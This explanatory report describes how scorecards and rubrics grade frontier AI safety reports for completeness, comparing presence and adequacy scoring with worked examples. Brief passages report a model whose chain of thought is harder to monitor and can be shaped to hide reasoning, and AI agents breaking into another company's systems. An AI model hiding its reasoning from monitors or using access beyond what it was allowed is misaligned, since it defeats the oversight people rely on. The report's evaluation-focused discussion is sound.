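# How Frontier AI Safety Reports Are Graded for Completeness

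## What is graded, and who does the grading

A frontier AI safety report is a developer's account of which dangers it tested an AI model for, what the tests found and what safeguards it put in place. Frontier models are today's most capable general-purpose models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies began publishing these reports voluntarily and in their own formats, which makes them hard to compare. Since 2023, several nonprofits and academic teams have listed what a developer should disclose or commit to, and have scored companies, policies and reports against those lists.

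### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

A system card is the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. Some companies call it a model card, and researchers often call it a model report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes it as public documentation of the safety testing behind a newly deployed model, such as tests of whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological weapons attack. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, from June 2026.

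AI developers have no common format for documenting their models. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models and found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covered safety testing most thoroughly, with biological and cybersecurity assessments and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) by several outside organizations. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 included interpretability studies and the welfare of the model, while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasized environmental footprint and community governance. Across the documentation of these five models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information.

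A risk report makes a case for how much risk a developer's models pose. It often covers several models and appears separately from any system card. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies on such reports, which it calls Risk Reports. Outside organizations can write them too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points to a 2026 risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For that report, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR use the strongest models they had internally.

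A safety framework comes before either document, at least in principle. It is a company policy that sets out in advance how the company will identify, measure and limit severe risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the usual mechanism, in which a company names capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop a biological weapon, and commits to testing whether its models are getting close to them. When a model gets close, the policy calls for tighter security around the model's weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could copy) and stronger safeguards on its use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024.

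Some of this reporting is no longer voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites, including how they handle risks from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues say that developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, and that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. SB 53 also requires a public transparency report with each new frontier model and confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 according to Mondaq's April 2026 note on the final law, requires the same quarterly reports. In Europe, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, whose signatories supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office.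 The Code also covers documents about individual models. A sample framework that METR (2025) based on it has sections on what "safety and security model reports" contain and how they are updated. Outside graders can read only the documents that these laws make public.

California's legislature gave its reasons in the text of SB 53. It found that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported in a "consistent and sufficient" way (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026).

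### The parts of a rubric

A rubric is a written set of criteria, with scoring levels, weights and a rule for combining the scores. A criterion is one item to look for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Its criteria range from simple ones, such as whether the report states the number of questions in a test, to demanding ones, such as whether it says what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

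Each criterion needs levels, each with an anchor, which is a description of what earns that level. Under STREAM, a test partially satisfies a criterion when the report includes every element on a "minimum" list, and fully satisfies it when the report also includes all or most of a longer list. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an academic project that scores companies on openness, gives every indicator (its word for a criterion) a name, a short definition, notes on which practices would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure.

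Weights set how much each criterion counts. Mamirov and colleagues give 4% of the total to documenting jailbreak tests, which check whether users can bypass a model's safeguards through prompts, and 0.5% to giving the model's release date. A combination rule, in their case a weighted sum, then turns the separate scores into a result. A grader can also leave out parts of this process, as Reed and colleagues do by publishing a grid of ratings for each test instead of an overall grade for each report.

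### The graders

The best-known scorecard is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026), issued twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts read evidence sheets and assign letter grades in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), and Mistral came last with an F (0.33).

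SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades safety frameworks. Its team borrowed criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and applied them to all twelve frameworks. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues give a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can check the basis for each score. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A hypothetical company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 51%. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's most recent update to July 2026, so these percentages may have changed.

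AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. He rebuilt it in May 2025, as *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) explains, and last updated it on September 15 of that year. His companion site, AI Safety Claims, examines what companies conclude from their tests for dangerous capabilities, and was last updated two weeks before AI Lab Watch. His verdict is the title of his essay about the project, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

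These projects use one another's work. The Future of Life Institute takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers do the scoring. It also uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, adding newer publications. Agreement between two of these scorecards is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

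The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more than safety. Its third edition, from December 2025, includes training data, labor, computing power, energy and the effects of models after release, as well as risks and safeguards. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Two smaller studies focus more closely on the documents themselves. The AI Transparency Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, used software to search the web for each model's documentation and three language models to rate what it found. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Reed and colleagues instead had three people closely read the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

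| Grader | What it grades | Criteria | Scale | Who scores | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Nine companies | 37 | Letter grades, A+ to F | Seven outside experts | Summer 2026 |
| SaferAI ratings, Stelling and colleagues | Twelve safety frameworks | 65 | 0–100% | SaferAI's researchers | Paper 2025, ratings updated July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies | Categories that open into finer items | Percentages | Stein-Perlman | September 2025, no longer maintained |
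| AI Safety Claims | Companies' reports of dangerous-capability tests | – | Written analysis | Stein-Perlman | September 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, through their flagship models | 100 | 0–100 | The index's academic team | December 2025 |
| AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues | Public documentation of 50 models | 23 in the text, 36 in the list of weights | Detailed, mentioned or absent | Three language models, by majority vote | December 2025 |
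| STREAM study, Reed and colleagues | Chemical and biological tests in three reports | 28 | Satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied | Two analysts, then a meeting of all three authors | October 2025 |

The Atlas paper repeatedly gives 23 subsections, but its list of weights has 36 rows, and the paper does not explain the difference. The STREAM study mentions both 28 and 23 criteria, and its checklist explains why. Some criteria are alternatives, with one set for tests that humans grade and another for tests that software grades, so no more than 23 can apply to a single test.

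### Few graders read one report from start to finish

The best-known scorecards cover either more than a company's system card or something different. The Future of Life Institute uses system cards as one kind of evidence, along with research papers, benchmark results, news reports, interviews with executives and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Six of its 37 indicators are in Risk Assessment, the domain closest to a system card's contents. Others concern whistleblower protection, military contracts and positions on legislation, so a developer could publish an excellent card and still get a poor grade. SaferAI grades what companies have promised in their frameworks, not the test results in their system cards.

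The Atlas gives each model its own score, but bases it on everything the search finds, including blog posts and code repositories. A model with a thin system card can score well if the missing material is elsewhere on the web.

The STREAM study by Reed and colleagues does grade individual reports, but only part of each. It covers benchmark tests for chemical and biological risk and leaves out red-teaming and human uplift studies (experiments on whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help). Quality varied even within that part. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The sample was also favorable, because the study chose companies that already published more detail than most.

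*Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes close to grading whole system cards. It scores how completely developers and others have reported evaluations of language models, but it works from the published record of evaluations and does not grade a system card as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 list of related work also includes no project that grades whole system cards or risk reports. The list omits both the Atlas and the STREAM study, so a small project of this kind could easily be missing from it too.

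### Present, good or safe

Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" on AI Lab Watch and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though in the comments he defended the numbers as much better than nothing. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The same question applies to every scorecard in the table, because a grade could mean that the required content is there, that the content is good, or that the developer is safe.

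The Gemini 2.5 Pro report gives results on six chemical and biological tests, so it passes a yes-or-no check for results. But it compares those results only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader cannot tell whether the scores are alarming. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the humans had taken a harder version of one test, which favors the model in that comparison. A grader who checks whether results are present would mark this report differently from one who checks whether they are informative, and neither mark would establish whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

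Completeness grading deals with presence and adequacy, and graders do not always separate the two. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described SaferAI's scale as running from 0%, for a principle the framework never mentions, to 100%, for measures the company has implemented in an exemplary way. This suggests that the scale measures both quality and practice. However, Stelling and colleagues state in their limitations that they assess the presence of commitments, not their quality, and that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does.

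A completeness score does not measure safety, since a report could earn full marks by thoroughly describing a dangerous model. *Evaluation Cards* also warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof that their testing was rigorous. The AI Safety Index tries to judge companies' safety practices, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that its scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs. The Future of Life Institute itself concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little about them.

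## Deciding which documents count as evidence

Before scoring, graders must decide what they are grading, which documents to read, and when to stop collecting new ones. These decisions can change a grade as much as the criteria do. For example, a company that describes its cyberattack tests only in a blog post passes a check for such tests if the rubric allows blog posts as evidence, but fails if it allows only system cards.

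### Models, families and companies

A grader can score a model, a policy or a whole company, and some rubrics mix these units. The Future of Life Institute grades companies, but its Risk Assessment domain covers the tests each company ran on its current flagship models.

A single model can be hard to grade because its system card may also cover others. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. It added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, and another a week later on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The card also reports tests of different versions of Astra. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested pre-release versions, including a "helpful-only" one that lacks the usual refusals. A rubric therefore needs a rule for whether results from these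 versions count for the model that customers use.

Comparisons with competitors raise the same problem. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page compares Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 but discloses in a footnote that some of the Claude scores on cybersecurity tasks come from Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safety filters switched on.

### Four rules for admitting documents

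The Future of Life Institute accepts the widest range of evidence, from system cards and blog posts to journalism, interviews and a company survey. Its staff prefer company documents to secondary reports, but use investigative journalism to learn about practices that companies have not disclosed.

Under this rule, a company gets credit for a safeguard no matter where it describes it, and bad news can count even if the company never published it. But the rule favors companies that publish a lot, and it depends on the staff finding the right page. Companies rarely disclose some practices, such as how much they invest in protecting model weights from theft, so the institute does not assess them.

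SaferAI had a similar rule for its first ratings, in 2024, which drew on all public documents, including system cards and research papers. It now reads only safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, whereas a system card or paper may describe something a company did once. Companies also publish very different amounts, so a grader who reads everything could favor larger companies. And system cards vary so much in depth, even between models from the same company, that they are difficult to grade consistently.

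One possible one-off is a red-teaming practice that Anthropic described in 2022. If Anthropic's current framework does not mention it, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic still uses it or dropped it after an experiment.

The narrower rule makes companies easier to compare, but a company gains from detailed promises whether or not it keeps them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, yet released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A grader who reads only frameworks can credit the promise but cannot take the missing card into account. A company with careful internal practices and a thin framework also scores poorly. SaferAI's researchers accept this because they chose criteria that they think companies ought to document publicly.

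This rule did not settle which Anthropic framework to grade, because in December 2025 Anthropic published a second one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI graded the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks each company for one report on its flagship model so that its team doesn't have to search for the evidence. The team compiled public information itself in 2023 and began requiring company reports in 2024. Some companies did not send a report for the 2025 edition, so Wan and colleagues gathered the evidence for six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI. They used AI agents to help with the search and checked every item the agents found.

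With one report per company, graders spend much less time searching, and companies can disclose information they have never published. However, companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend substantially on how much effort each company makes. The 2025 edition also has two evidence rules in practice, since seven companies prepared their own reports and six did not.

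The Atlas uses only search results as evidence and requests no information from companies. For each item in its framework, software writes search queries and sends them to Perplexity's search service. Mamirov and colleagues argue that this matches what a regulator or customer could find without a developer's help. The weakness is that the search can miss a disclosure deep in a long document, and the model then loses the same points as if the developer had never written it.

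### How inconsistent the documentation is

Mamirov and colleagues also tried to measure how much section names vary in the documents graders have to search. They grouped the 947 section names they had counted by topic, using fuzzy matching, which pairs pieces of text that are similar but not identical. Usage information appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38, and even license information under eight.

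These counts are good evidence that software cannot find safety information by looking for a standard heading. They are weaker evidence about frontier developers, because about 95% of the sample is Hugging Face cards for models of many types and sizes. They also measure only how differently developers name their sections. Following a single model helps show how many places one developer spreads its findings across.

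### Following GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's documents

When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it had made two findings that any safety grader would look for. It had decided that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It had also found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One way to catch a model misbehaving is to read its chain of thought, the text it produces while working toward an answer, and Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information.

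OpenAI announced the cyber decision on September 1 in a post called *Path to Astra*, before the system card came out. It also said that week that only a small group of trusted testers would get the most powerful cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A grader who stopped collecting evidence on September 2 would have the decision but not the system card.

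The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the model's achievements, including a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. eWeek wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that the more consequential details were in the company's safety disclosures. One of these, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), is a page with seven numbered points. The first gives the Critical decision and the fifth gives the drop in monitorability. The page has no cyber test scores, and OpenAI refers readers to the full system card for more information.

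The system card reprints the overview as its first section and gives the details much later. Section 9, on monitorability, includes a set of tests in which OpenAI told models to write their chain of thought in a particular way, such as using only lowercase letters. Astra managed this 60.9% of the time on medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as a warning sign because a model that can control its chain of thought might be able to hide its reasoning from a monitor.

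The cyber tests are in section 10. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser, though experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI also warns that the perfect ExploitBench score may be inflated, because Astra may have had information about some of the flaws before the test. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that.

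Suppose that a rubric has five yes-or-no items covering these findings. The overview and the card would score as follows.

| Item | Safety overview alone | System card alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decision that Astra reached the Critical cyber level | Yes | Yes |
| Results of cyber tests | No | Yes |
| Warning about weaknesses in those tests | No | Yes |
| Finding that monitorability fell | Yes | Yes |
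| Measurements behind that finding | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **2 of 5** | **5 of 5** |

*Path to Astra* earns the point for the Critical decision. The opening claims on the launch page also earn one point, for the ExploitBench result. A grader who read only those claims would have no reason to doubt the 100% figure.

OpenAI's disclosures on these five items were all in one document, though a grader had to open the right one and read as far as section 10. Timing is an exception. In the card's account of internal use, OpenAI says that "soon after" it tightened its controls in response to the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents had broken into that company's systems, it determined that Astra might reach the Critical level. It gives no date there. To assess when a developer recognized a danger and what it did next, a grader would also need OpenAI's earlier announcements.

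Anthropic puts its overall case about risk in its Risk Reports rather than its system cards, so a grader who reads only a system card may wrongly mark that case as missing. A grader who reads both has to decide whether one Risk Report earns points for every model it covers. The grader also has to decide how long the report stays valid, since a newer model may have abilities that the report doesn't address.

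### Choices that a rubric should put in writing

The Astra example shows why graders need a rule about references. OpenAI ends its overview with a link to the system card. If graders count the whole card as evidence because of that link, the overview's score rises from 2 to 5 with no change to its text. But that rule would also give full marks to a page containing only links. A stricter rule would count a linked document only where the developer attaches the link to a particular claim. OpenAI put links beside the overview's monitorability claims but not beside its cyber claims, so the overview would gain at most one point.

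Developers also reuse evidence from earlier models. In the biology section of the Astra card, OpenAI lists "previous wet-lab uplift studies" among its evidence, alongside new tests. An earlier result could understate what a newer model can do, but ignoring such studies altogether seems too harsh, because they are expensive and may still be informative. Graders could reasonably give credit when the developer names the model in the original study and explains why the result still applies.

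Documents can also change after release. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card has entries on three dates in September. On September 9, it expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart to reduce confusion. On September 22, it corrected health scores that it had produced with a misconfigured test. A grader needs the original version to judge what customers could know when they started using the model, but the latest version is better for judging the record OpenAI eventually left. A grader who saves a copy on release day can score both.

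Scorecards that cover whole companies exclude documents published after a cut-off date. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and published its grades in July. The scorecard's introduction discusses Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic released that model after the cut-off, so its system card could not affect Anthropic's grade. The institute chose its companies even earlier, using a leaderboard from April 11, and DeepSeek released its V4 model after that selection. SaferAI's paper covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because version 3.0 appeared after the assessment period closed.

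Every grader has to stop collecting evidence at some point, so these gaps are not mistakes, but they make the results go out of date quickly. OpenAI's C+ for Risk Assessment in the Summer 2026 index is based on evidence that predates the Astra card by at least three months. Rerunning the Atlas's search can avoid this problem, but two people who run it on different days may grade different evidence.

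Graders also need a way to handle contradictions. The Lithuanian version of OpenAI's launch page gives Astra's score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%, while the Filipino version gives 99%, possibly because of rounding. A mismatch can also have a legitimate explanation. OpenAI changed ExploitBench's scoring slightly after publishing the GPT-5.6 Sol card, so scores in the two cards are not directly comparable.

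News reports can introduce further differences. eWeek attributes the phrase "substantial decrease" in monitorability to the safety overview, but it comes from the system card. In the overview, OpenAI says only that monitorability "has decreased". But reporters sometimes supply a number that is hard to get from the original. The system card shows Astra's result on ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, in a chart and gives no overall score in the text. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives the score as 42.4%, which would help a grader whose software cannot read charts.

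Graders can settle most contradictions between sources with a simple ranking that puts the developer's most detailed technical document first, its summaries next and press reports last. They should not rely on this ranking when the contradiction is about something important, such as whether a model reached a danger threshold. It would be safer to withhold the point and record the conflict until the developer explains it.

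It is harder to decide whether developers should lose points for spreading information across several documents. Readers are worse off if they have to search five of them, and a penalty would encourage developers to put the information in one place. But there can be good reasons to split it up, such as using one risk report for several models to avoid repeating the same argument in every system card.

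A penalty also makes the final score harder to interpret. Suppose a grader starts from the Astra overview and gives half credit for anything found only in the linked system card. The score is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. It would be 40% if the grader counted only the overview, and 100% if content in the system card received full credit. All three scores describe the same disclosures, and someone who sees only the 70% can't tell whether OpenAI left things out or put them in another document. A clearer method would give full credit for content wherever it appears and separately report how many documents the grader had to open to find it.

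## Recording presence and judging adequacy

After graders decide which documents count, they score each report on each criterion. A presence score is a yes or no for whether the required content appears at all. An adequacy score is a grade for how good, specific or sufficient that content is. The choice between these scores can determine which of two reports ranks higher.

### Two invented reports

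A rubric might have four criteria: tests for biological risk, tests for cyber risk, tests for loss of control (whether the model might evade or resist human oversight), and testing by outside organizations.

Report A has one sentence each on biology, cyber, loss of control and external testing. The sentence on biology reads, "We tested the model for biological risks and found no significant concerns," and the other three are just as short. Report B covers cyber tests and external testing in depth, with the tasks, scores, conditions and known weaknesses, but has nothing on biology or loss of control.

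One grader records whether content is present. Another scores how adequate it is from 0 to 100%, giving 25% to each of Report A's sentences and 90% to each of Report B's two detailed sections.

| Criterion | A, presence | B, presence | A, adequacy | B, adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological tests | Yes | No | 25% | 0% |
| Cyber tests | Yes | Yes | 25% | 90% |
| Loss-of-control tests | Yes | No | 25% | 0% |
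| External testing | Yes | Yes | 25% | 90% |
| **Average** | **100%** | **50%** | **25%** | **45%** |

Report A scores 50 points higher than Report B on presence and 20 points lower on adequacy, though neither grader has made a mistake. Report A tells readers that the developer at least looked at biological risk, which they can't determine from Report B. But readers can examine the cyber results in Report B, while they have to take everything in Report A on trust.

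The reversal also depends on the levels the second grader chose. If A's sentences earned 50% each, A would average 50% and again score higher. If B's two sections earned 50% each, the reports would tie at 25%. The wording of the rubric's anchors can therefore change which report ranks higher.

### One point or none

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each indicator one point or zero. One indicator reads, "Are the specific capabilities or tasks that were optimized for during post-training disclosed?" Post-training is the stage after a model's main training that shapes how it behaves. A company could earn the point by listing tasks such as writing code, solving math problems and operating a web browser, but not by describing its model as capable of "text generation".

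That description might have earned a point before 2025, because the old indicator accepted "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues concluded that some of their indicators had been rewarding useless disclosures, and they made the wording stricter.

The index's team kept the yes-or-no score but built a judgment about quality into the new wording. The team makes that judgment once, when it writes the indicator, instead of leaving it to the grader each time. If the rubric for the invented reports were changed in the same way, to give a point only when a report names its tests and gives their results, A would fall from 100% to 0%, and B would stay at 50%.

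A drawback of strict wording is that partial disclosure earns no credit. Another indicator is worded, "Are all basic model properties disclosed?" *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the research center behind the index, explains that these properties include the types of input and output and the model's size, components and architecture. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points on this indicator or any other in its group. Yet Wan and colleagues list the input and output types of every model they scored, so these companies presumably lost the point for not disclosing something else, such as size or architecture. A reader who sees only the zero can't distinguish them from a company that disclosed nothing.

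Wan and colleagues recover some of this detail by splitting a subject into several yes-or-no indicators, which work like a scale when added together. On risk, they ask separately whether the developer names the risks it considered, whether it tested for them before release and published the results at release, and whether it supplies the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Two more indicators cover outside evaluators. A company that publishes only a table of results could earn the point for testing but not the one for repeatability.

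### Counting filled fields

Graders can also give part credit without judging quality. *Evaluation Cards* does this for benchmarks, which are standardized tests of AI models. Each benchmark has a record with 28 fields, covering matters such as its goals, intended uses and known limitations. The completeness score is the average across those fields:

$$C(b) = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{f} s(f,b)$$

Here *b* is the benchmark and *s(f,b)* is its score on field *f*. A simple field scores 1 if it has content and 0 if it is empty. A field with several sub-items scores the share of sub-items that have content, so two out of four gives 0.5. A benchmark with ten simple fields filled, one field half filled and the rest empty would score 10.5 out of 28, or 37.5%.

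Suppose the four-part rubric worked the same way, with four sub-items for each kind of testing: the finding, the tasks, the conditions and the weaknesses. Each of A's sentences would supply only the finding, so A would score 25%. B would supply all four sub-items for two kinds of testing and score 50%. B would again score higher, this time without the grader having to judge how good its sections are.

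The method's weakness is that it credits any filled field, regardless of content, so a vague phrase under "known limitations" scores the same as a careful page. *Evaluation Cards* describes this limit as "adequacy not rigor", but a count of filled fields still measures presence, only on a finer scale.

*Evaluation Cards* also has a separate signal for reproducibility, meaning whether someone else could rerun the test. For an ordinary test, the record must include the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum output length. For tests of AI agents, it must also include the software that ran the test, the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the agent. The system flags a result if any required setting is missing, and the flag is the same whether one is missing or all of them are.

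Completeness and reproducibility checks can therefore give opposite results for the same record. In a simplified case with one result per benchmark, a record that contained only the temperature and the maximum output length would pass the reproducibility check, but its completeness would be 2 out of 28, or about 7%. An engineer could repeat the test from that record without knowing what the test was meant to show. A record that contained everything except those two settings would be 93% complete and explain the test thoroughly, but it would still get the flag because a reader couldn't repeat the test from it.

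Actual records do badly on both measures. The median benchmark scores 10.7%, equivalent to three filled fields out of 28, and 96.5% of results lack at least one setting needed to repeat them. The completeness figure may understate how much has been published, though, because much of the background information comes from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching entry there. The median benchmark is probably one of the other 424, and it may be well documented somewhere the software didn't look. An empty field therefore doesn't show that nobody published the information.

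### Scales with written levels

SaferAI scores each criterion on seven levels. The anchors, in shortened form, are as follows.

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare reference with almost no detail |
| 25% | Limited information, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with decent information but important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
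| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | Exemplary treatment of every aspect |

The scale's steps are smaller at the two ends than in the middle. Stelling and colleagues explain that separating no mention from a slight one takes more precision than separating two middling answers. Many scores also fall near the bottom of the scale, since the median company scored 18% overall.

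One criterion is whether a company has a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 indicate in their frameworks that red-teaming might find new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them describes a process designed to find such risks. These are real examples of the kind of sentence in Report A. A rubric that gave a point for any mention would have given all three full marks on this criterion.

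The seven anchors are the same for every criterion, so SaferAI adds a checklist to each criterion. Criterion 2.1.1.1 reads, "Risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks." Risk tolerance is the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept. To meet the checklist, the company must state its risk tolerance clearly and explicitly for each area of risk, but it can use a description instead of a number.

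A company could meet the criterion for defining its risk tolerance by stating the most economic damage it would accept from cyberattacks and the most deaths it would accept from biological weapons. It could also describe a scenario it refuses to allow, such as a person with no training using its model to produce a dangerous virus. A promise to keep risks "acceptable" would fall short because it doesn't specify which risks the company accepts. Every company scored below 25% on this criterion, which Stelling and colleagues attribute partly to words like "severe" and "acceptable".

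*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) asks graders for a more demanding judgment than whether an item is present. They give a framework one of six grades, from A to F, on each of seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. The grade depends on how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means that almost every part needs work.

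The credibility criterion measures how likely a framework is to keep risks at an acceptable level if the company follows it. Graders look for a clear explanation of how the measures would reduce risk, evidence that it is right, and agreement among experts. A detailed, precise framework could therefore get an F for credibility if its measures wouldn't work.

Alaga and colleagues list 21 indicators to guide graders but advise grading only the seven criteria, because grading every indicator would often take too long. They also warn that the middle grades may be hard to tell apart. SaferAI's wide steps between 25% and 75% help with this problem, though SaferAI gives a different reason for them.

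The Future of Life Institute leaves even more to its experts. They grade whole domains, so individual indicators don't get scores. In Risk Assessment, a reviewer reads evidence ranging from dangerous-capability tests to rewards for people who report flaws, then chooses a single letter grade. In other domains, the evidence mixes simple facts, such as whether a company signed the EU's Code of Practice, with matters that need judgment, such as whether its plan for extreme risks is credible. Reviewers decide how much each indicator matters.

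The institute grades companies against absolute standards, so the whole industry can do badly. The best grade in the existential safety domain was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. A grader who ranked the companies against one another might have given the leader an A.

It is hard to predict how such a panel would grade the invented reports. The rules would allow one reviewer to fail B for leaving out biological risk and another to reward it for including the only informative testing in either report.

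### Why "may" scores below "will"

SaferAI's graders give lower scores to commitments with discretionary wording. Suppose one company writes, "If the model reaches the threshold, we may consider delaying its release," and another writes, "If the model reaches the threshold, we will delay its release until our safeguards pass testing." If both companies' models reach the threshold and both companies release them before their safeguards pass testing, only the second company has broken its promise.

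Stelling and colleagues mark the first promise down because one purpose of a safety framework is to commit a company to its practices before a danger appears. Staff, regulators and the public can then examine the plan while there is still time to change it. The researchers found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development.

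One reasonable objection to this rule is that the science is unsettled, and a company that commits to a particular test or safeguard may later discover a better one. Careful companies might then write "may" out of honesty and score lower than companies that promise things they don't understand. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be pragmatic, but it still leaves outsiders with less to check. They also accept that an independent auditor who sees what a company does can hold it to account without a firm public promise. Some of SaferAI's criteria give credit for such audits.

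The rule makes sense for promises but not for test results. A developer who writes in a system card that a model "may help a novice plan an attack" is reporting uncertainty about a finding. Marking that sentence down would encourage developers to sound more confident than their evidence allows.

### Does a graded scale measure quality?

SaferAI's percentage scale includes standards of quality. An approach must demonstrate "expertise" to earn 75%, and its implementation must appear "complete, robust, and mature" to earn 90%. But the format of a score, whether yes-or-no or a percentage, does not reliably show whether it measures presence or quality.

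But Stelling and colleagues say they assess only presence. They explain that a company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also score well for promising outside audits and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. The anchors' references to implementation are especially hard to apply, because a framework doesn't show what a company has implemented.

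The scores suggest that the grading falls somewhere between recording presence and judging adequacy. One of SaferAI's criteria asks companies to justify the risks they leave out. Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological risks, along with the risk of models replicating themselves, arguing in its framework that research on how likely these dangers are is still methodologically immature. Cohere scored 10% or less on this criterion, but it should have done well if the graders had checked only whether a reason was present. They may have found the argument weak, or the checklist may have required more than Cohere supplied.

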